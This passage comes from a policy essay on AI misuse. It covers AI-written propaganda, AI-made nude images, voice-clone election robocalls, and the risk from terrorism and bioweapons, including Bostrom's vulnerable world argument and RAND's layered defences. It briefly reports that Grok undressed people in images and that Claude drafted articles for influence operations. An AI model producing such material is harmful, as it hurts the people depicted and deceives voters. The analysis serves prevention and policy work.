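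Propaganda could be harmful despite the low ratings. Anthropic stopped some of the operations before they could build an audience, which may partly explain why they failed. Anthropic also can't see what happens to material after it leaves Claude, and a campaign could affect a close election without reaching many people.

The view that scarce attention limits AI persuasion is convincing for fake news sites and unwanted messages, but weaker for chatbots that people already consult. A company that trained a popular chatbot to favour one candidate would already have an audience. The main limits would be its own policies, the risk of exposure and the availability of rival chatbots.

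The law does little to restrict persuasion itself, because democracies protect political speech. In 2025 a US federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive election deepfakes. EU rules require labels on political advertisements and machine-readable marks on AI-made content, but people who run covert operations have every reason to ignore these rules. Social media companies' policies against fake accounts are often the only rules that anyone enforces.

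### Do the rules reduce these harms?

In a small experiment described in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks.

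The difference is far too large to be due to chance. US copyright law gave X a legal reason to act quickly, which its own policy did not. The result suggests that the Take It Down Act could greatly speed up removal. But the experiment covered only one platform, before the Act, and did not test whether faster removal means fewer people see an image or deters people from making more.

Police can find some offenders. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that an operation against AI-made child abuse imagery had identified 273 suspects in 19 countries and led to 25 arrests. The operation began with a man in Denmark who sold access to images he had made, which allowed police to trace his customers. Police have much less evidence to follow when someone makes images at home and never shares them.

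A case from New Hampshire shows that even an identified offender may escape conviction. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged phone calls in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden, then president, discouraged people from voting in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said it had cost $1 and taken less than 20 minutes. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone calls, fined Kramer $6 million and ruled that the law on automated calls covers cloned voices. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all criminal charges.

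Action against dedicated tools has had some effect on the best-known services. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten were offline or unavailable in California. Nobody has published good evidence on how many of their users stopped and how many found another site. The EU ban applies only from December 2, 2026, which is too recent for any evidence of its effect, and parts of the UK's 2026 Act take effect only when ministers bring them into force.

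Company policy can work faster than any of these laws, as the Grok episode showed, but that depends on the company. Grok could undress people in images because its developer gave it that ability without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's bans ended some influence operations early, but the operations had already used Claude to write thousands of articles.

The rules probably do most to stop casual misuse. Many of the people who asked Grok to undress someone were using a feature in an app they already had open, and some would not have searched for or installed a dedicated tool. People who already run their own software are harder to stop, and for them the threat of prosecution matters more than any platform's policy.

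None of this evidence measures how much harm the rules prevent. Hotline counts rise when the public reports more, and they can fall when offenders move somewhere analysts cannot see. Researchers could learn more by repeating Qiwei and colleagues' experiment on many platforms, now that the 48-hour deadline applies in the United States. They could also include unreported cases by regularly surveying people about whether anyone has made a sexual image of them or defrauded them with a cloned voice. The UK, the US and the EU introduced their rules at different times, so these surveys could also show whether harm grew more slowly where the rules came first.

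## When a barrier falls, does harm follow?

Fake nude images spread across X within days of becoming easy to make. The number of attacks meant to kill many people depends less on how easy they are. Most adults in rich countries could drive a car into a crowd, yet hardly any do. So the effect of a falling barrier also depends on how many people want to do the harm and what other obstacles they face.

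### Why easy attacks are rare

The simplest explanation is that few people want to kill large numbers of strangers. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, and about half of them killed nobody. Many groups want publicity or concessions, and a massacre can drive away supporters. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins made this argument in 1975, though he later qualified it when some groups began to seek high death tolls.

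Guns are easy to buy in the United States, so its public mass shootings give a rough idea of how many people are willing to kill many others. The Violence Project, a research group, has counted about 200 people since 1966 who killed four or more in a public shooting. In a country of about 340 million, that is fewer than one person in a million. The count leaves out people whom the police stopped in time, and wanting to kill a dozen people is different from wanting to kill millions.

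*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* disputes this explanation for biological weapons. It argues that bioterrorism is rare mostly because of technological limits, and that large numbers of people would cause a catastrophe if they had the means. The record partly supports this view. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the weapons are hard to build and use. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), terrorists since 2001 have experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality. Some groups clearly had the motive but lacked the ability, but a few dozen failures do not show that large numbers of other people would cause a catastrophe if they could.

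Attackers also prefer methods they know will work. Guns and explosives account for most attacks in the Maryland database. The database that Amazon used for its uplift study contains only 387 chemical plots, or roughly one for every 500 attacks of all kinds in the Maryland data. But this preference can change quickly, so it may protect people from a new weapon only until somebody demonstrates it. Lorries had been available for a century when a man killed 86 people in Nice with a rented one in July 2016. Over the next 16 months, others used vehicles to attack crowds in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York.

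Many plots fail because someone notices them. *Building on Clues* (Strom et al., 2010) studied 86 plots in the United States and found that observations by police or the public exposed more than 80% of those that failed. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) found that even among 119 lone attackers, about 64% had told family or friends what they intended. AI could weaken this protection if plotters take their questions to a chatbot instead of another person. A company may notice those questions on its own service, but nobody will see them if the model runs on the plotter's computer.

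The evidence for deterrence is strongest for crimes whose perpetrators hope to get away. William Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, found that hijackings fell as capture and prison became more likely and sentences grew longer. The threat of prison does little to deter people who expect to die, but many hijackers of that period wanted ransom or a flight to Cuba.

A small number of attacks can account for most of the deaths. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite research suggesting that deaths from chemical and biological terrorism follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack only about three times less likely. If that pattern held at every scale, attacks that killed 10,000 people would be about 30 times rarer than attacks that killed ten, but each would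 kill 1,000 times as many, so together they would cause about 30 times as many deaths. Extending the pattern far beyond the largest attack on record is speculative, but if it holds even roughly, decades with few deaths are poor evidence that the risk is small.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones?

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson set out a simple way to compare attackers in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). In their model, an actor has to pass a series of independent steps to release a biological weapon. The chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for actors with little power, meaning few resources and skills, then rises steeply and levels off near 100%. Power itself follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. If *N* actors each have a probability *p* of passing any one step, and there are *n* steps, the expected number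 of successes is:

*N* × *p*^*n*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing a step and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance, and that all of them try.

| Steps needed | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 2% |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 | 14% |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 | 60% |
| 3 | 100 | 7.3 | 93% |

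With six steps, the culprit is almost certainly one of the strong actors. Removing two steps hardly changes how often strong actors succeed, but it multiplies the weak actors' successes by 100. Sandberg and Nelson also found that a powerful perpetrator is more likely when there are many steps, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number falls. An AI agent that carries out a step for its user has much the same effect as removing that step, which may be why computer attacks by unskilled people have increased so fast. Removing an easy step matters much less, because in the model the hardest step limits an actor most, as it did for the banknote forger.

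The model shows who is more likely to be responsible if an attack happens, but not how likely an attack is. It also rests on assumed curves, not data on real attackers. States have far more power than students but also more to lose, so the share who try will differ. The best-known case fits the model's prediction that the perpetrator would be capable. Participants in a Swiss project, described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, could name only one large-scale misuse of life science research, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, although he died before any trial.

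Nelson and the former Pentagon official Rebecca Hersman have since argued that AI companies focus too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes their warning that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

AI will probably help different attackers in different ways. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can pool its members' skills to act on the same information. Insiders need less help because they are already past many of the checks. A state gains least relative to what it could do before, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when the state has specialists and advanced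 laboratories to make use of it.

### The vulnerable world argument

If destruction became easy enough, it might happen even though very few people want it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Among billions of people, some would have destroyed a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

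He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. His argument has four premises, all at least partly empirical.

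| Premise | What the evidence can show |
|---|---|
| Some future technology will make mass destruction possible | Researchers can examine known technologies, but cannot rule out an unknown one |
| A few people would use it even at great cost to themselves | Such people exist, but their number is very uncertain |
| Governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group | True today: police foil many plots and miss others |
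| Governments cannot reliably cooperate when vital interests are at stake | Largely true today, though nuclear treaties have had some success |

Bostrom calls the people in the second premise the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people. If exactly one in a million would use a weapon, and ability is independent of willingness, the chance that at least one person able to use it would do so is 0.1% when 1,000 people have the ability, 63% when a million do, and practically 100% when ten million do. A barrier that limits an ability to a thousand specialists therefore provides a lot of protection, even if we can't identify anyone it stops.

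A weapon can threaten civilisation without being extremely easy to use. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people must work for a year to get a weapon. Civilisation would probably survive if the weapon were one small nuclear bomb, but one successful team would be enough to devastate it if the weapon were a disease that could kill billions from a single release.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computers. He also worries that extreme scenarios are a bad basis for policy. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) make a similar complaint in *Possible Is Not Plausible* about how nightmare scenarios shape policy on unconventional weapons. Hanson's point counts against anyone who says the world is already growing more vulnerable. It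 is weaker against Bostrom, who leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and worries about a discovery that might break with past trends. Data on computer attacks may be starting to show the trend Hanson asked about, although these attacks have not killed on any comparable scale.

Persuading people not to want destruction would do little to prevent it. Suppose the number of willing people needed for a catastrophe is equally likely to fall in any of five orders of magnitude. Persuading half of the willing people to change their minds would reduce their number by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which would prevent the catastrophe in about 6% of cases. Bostrom estimates 5% to 10%.

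That leaves him with surveillance, and he describes a world in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He does not recommend building it, and he says he leaves most of the drawbacks aside. They are severe, because a government with such a system would no longer need the informers and clerks whose reluctance has sometimes limited repression. His more practical argument, for now, is that narrower measures can protect against particular dangers. One of his examples is having a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anyone own a synthesizer.

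### When a rule replaced a lost barrier

Governments have faced smaller versions of this problem. Once air travel became common, anyone who could buy a ticket could get close to a pilot, and dozens of people a year hijacked aircraft. From January 1973, US airports had to screen every passenger. Landes estimated that if passengers had not been screened and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 additional hijackings over the next four years. Eleven took place, so by his estimate the measures prevented roughly 80% to 85% of the hijackings that would otherwise have happened, at a cost of $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each one prevented.

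Some terrorists switched to other crimes after airports installed metal detectors. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) found that hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose, as did assassinations. The hijackers of September 11, 2001, passed through airport screening and killed nearly 3,000 people, which shows that a rule can greatly reduce the number of attacks and still fail to prevent the one that does most of the damage.

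Controls on buying explosive ingredients are a closer parallel to AI, because the internet had made the knowledge easier to find. Since September 2014, EU law has restricted the public's access to certain chemicals and required sellers to report suspicious purchases, and a stricter version took effect in 2021. Attackers nevertheless used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. A simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the law's effect, because there are too few bombings and too many other things changed.

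Illegal drugs provide better measurements because far more people make them. In 1995 US authorities shut down two companies that supplied much of the raw material for methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20% and related hospital admissions halved. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and most of the other effects had faded within 18 months. A decade later, the effect of limits on shop purchases also partly faded. Police discovered about 24,000 laboratories and dump sites in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007, but the number was back up to about 15,000 by 2010, and Mexican producers were supplying more of the market.

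Drug makers have customers and a steady income, so they have a strong reason to look for new supplies. A lone attacker has less money, fewer contacts and perhaps only one attempt, so the same control might delay them for longer. Displacement also matters less when the substitute is less destructive, because someone who gives up on a biological weapon and uses a gun may still kill people but will not kill millions.

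### Restrict, control or prepare?

Proposals for dealing with AI misuse differ mainly in where they would place new rules. Some would restrict what AI models can do or who may use them. Others would guard the physical materials an attacker needs, or prepare society to withstand an attack. Each protects against some attackers much better than others.

| Approach | Most useful against | Least useful against |
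|---|---|---|
| Restricting AI capabilities | Novices who depend on public models | States, and anyone with a capable open-weight model |
| Controlling materials and equipment | Individuals and small groups that have to buy what they need | States, and insiders who already have access |
| Spotting and sharing warning signs | Groups that must recruit, ask questions and place orders | A careful person working alone, or a state inside its own borders |
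| Building resilience | Any attacker, since it limits the damage | Someone satisfied with a small attack |
| Threatening retaliation | States with much to lose | People willing to die |

Restrictions on AI take effect before anyone has bought anything, but Anderljung and Hazell warn that they hinder many legitimate users. They also come late for much of the software used in biology. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the leading tools it examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Restricting the next frontier model may still allow more time for other defences, even if an open-weight equivalent appears within months.

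Physical controls work whether or not the attacker used AI. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* gives this as a reason to place safeguards at several steps of the process. But these controls depend on attackers having poorer access to equipment than everyone else. RAND's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) concludes that biology favours the attacker in every respect except access to equipment, and that cheaper biotechnology could reduce the defender's advantage there.

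Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs protection that does not depend on keeping models away from people or making every model safe. They accept slowing change as a useful way to gain time, but not as a goal in itself. Their article sets out a research programme and offers little evidence of how much harm resilience would prevent.

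Resilience could help a lot in an epidemic. If cases double every week, detecting an outbreak four weeks earlier means the response begins with one-sixteenth as many cases. Resilience helps the first victims less, and it doesn't help someone whose voice a fraudster has already cloned. It also has to be in place before an attack or outbreak, whereas a company can change a model's safeguards in a day.

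RAND combined these approaches in a strategy published in August 2026. It covers only biological events at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, and focuses on preventing a release. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the researchers divided possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual to a state with scientific capabilities close to America's. The strategy's nine measures would manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers.

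No single measure works against all six profiles. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training. Ideological groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while the reverse is true of states. Sharing warning signs between organizations would help with attackers in between. An AI company may see an odd question, a DNA supplier may see an odd order, and a government agency may see an odd trip, but these signs don't mean much until someone compares them.

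The value of overlapping measures depends on how many apply. If four independent measures each had a 50% chance of stopping an attempt, only about 6% of attempts would get past them all. If only one of the four applied to a state, half of the state's attempts would get through. Measures can also fail together, for instance when an insider has the credentials to pass several checks.

A RAND report recommends restricting access to some biological data as well as restricting AI. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*) that most biological data is freely available because scientists collect it to make discoveries and save lives. She wants scientists to keep producing this data, but with only legitimate scientists allowed to use the datasets most open to misuse. Restricting access could slow research, and it would not stop a government that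 can run the experiments itself.

### Deterring a state

A government has its own laboratories, specialists and AI models, so other countries can seldom block its weapons programme, but they can try to convince it that an attack would fail or bring retaliation. States have also had practical reasons for restraint. CNAS considered large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, and an epidemic could easily reach the attacker's own population. If AI helped make these weapons easier to control, states that already had the materials and skills would have less reason to hold back.

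The threat of retaliation works only if the victim can tell who was responsible. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that biological risks increasingly resemble a mixture of nuclear and computer threats. An attack could kill on a nuclear scale, but the victim of an outbreak, like the victim of a computer intrusion, may not know who caused it or whether it was deliberate. The report therefore treats the ability to identify the attacker as part of deterrence.

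Preparation can deter an attack even when the attacker might never be identified. A country that can detect an outbreak early and produce vaccines quickly gives an attacker less to gain. RAND also counts public health preparedness as deterrence in its strategy, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building layered defences before AI-enabled weapons become demonstrably effective. This deterrence depends on the attacker weighing gains against losses, which is more plausible for a government than for an apocalyptic cult.

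Several of RAND's measures would be weaker if only the United States adopted them. The hardest would take more than four years to build, far longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the best public models. Guerra told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, but a country that waited for proof of that before starting to build would then go more than four years without the hardest measures in place.
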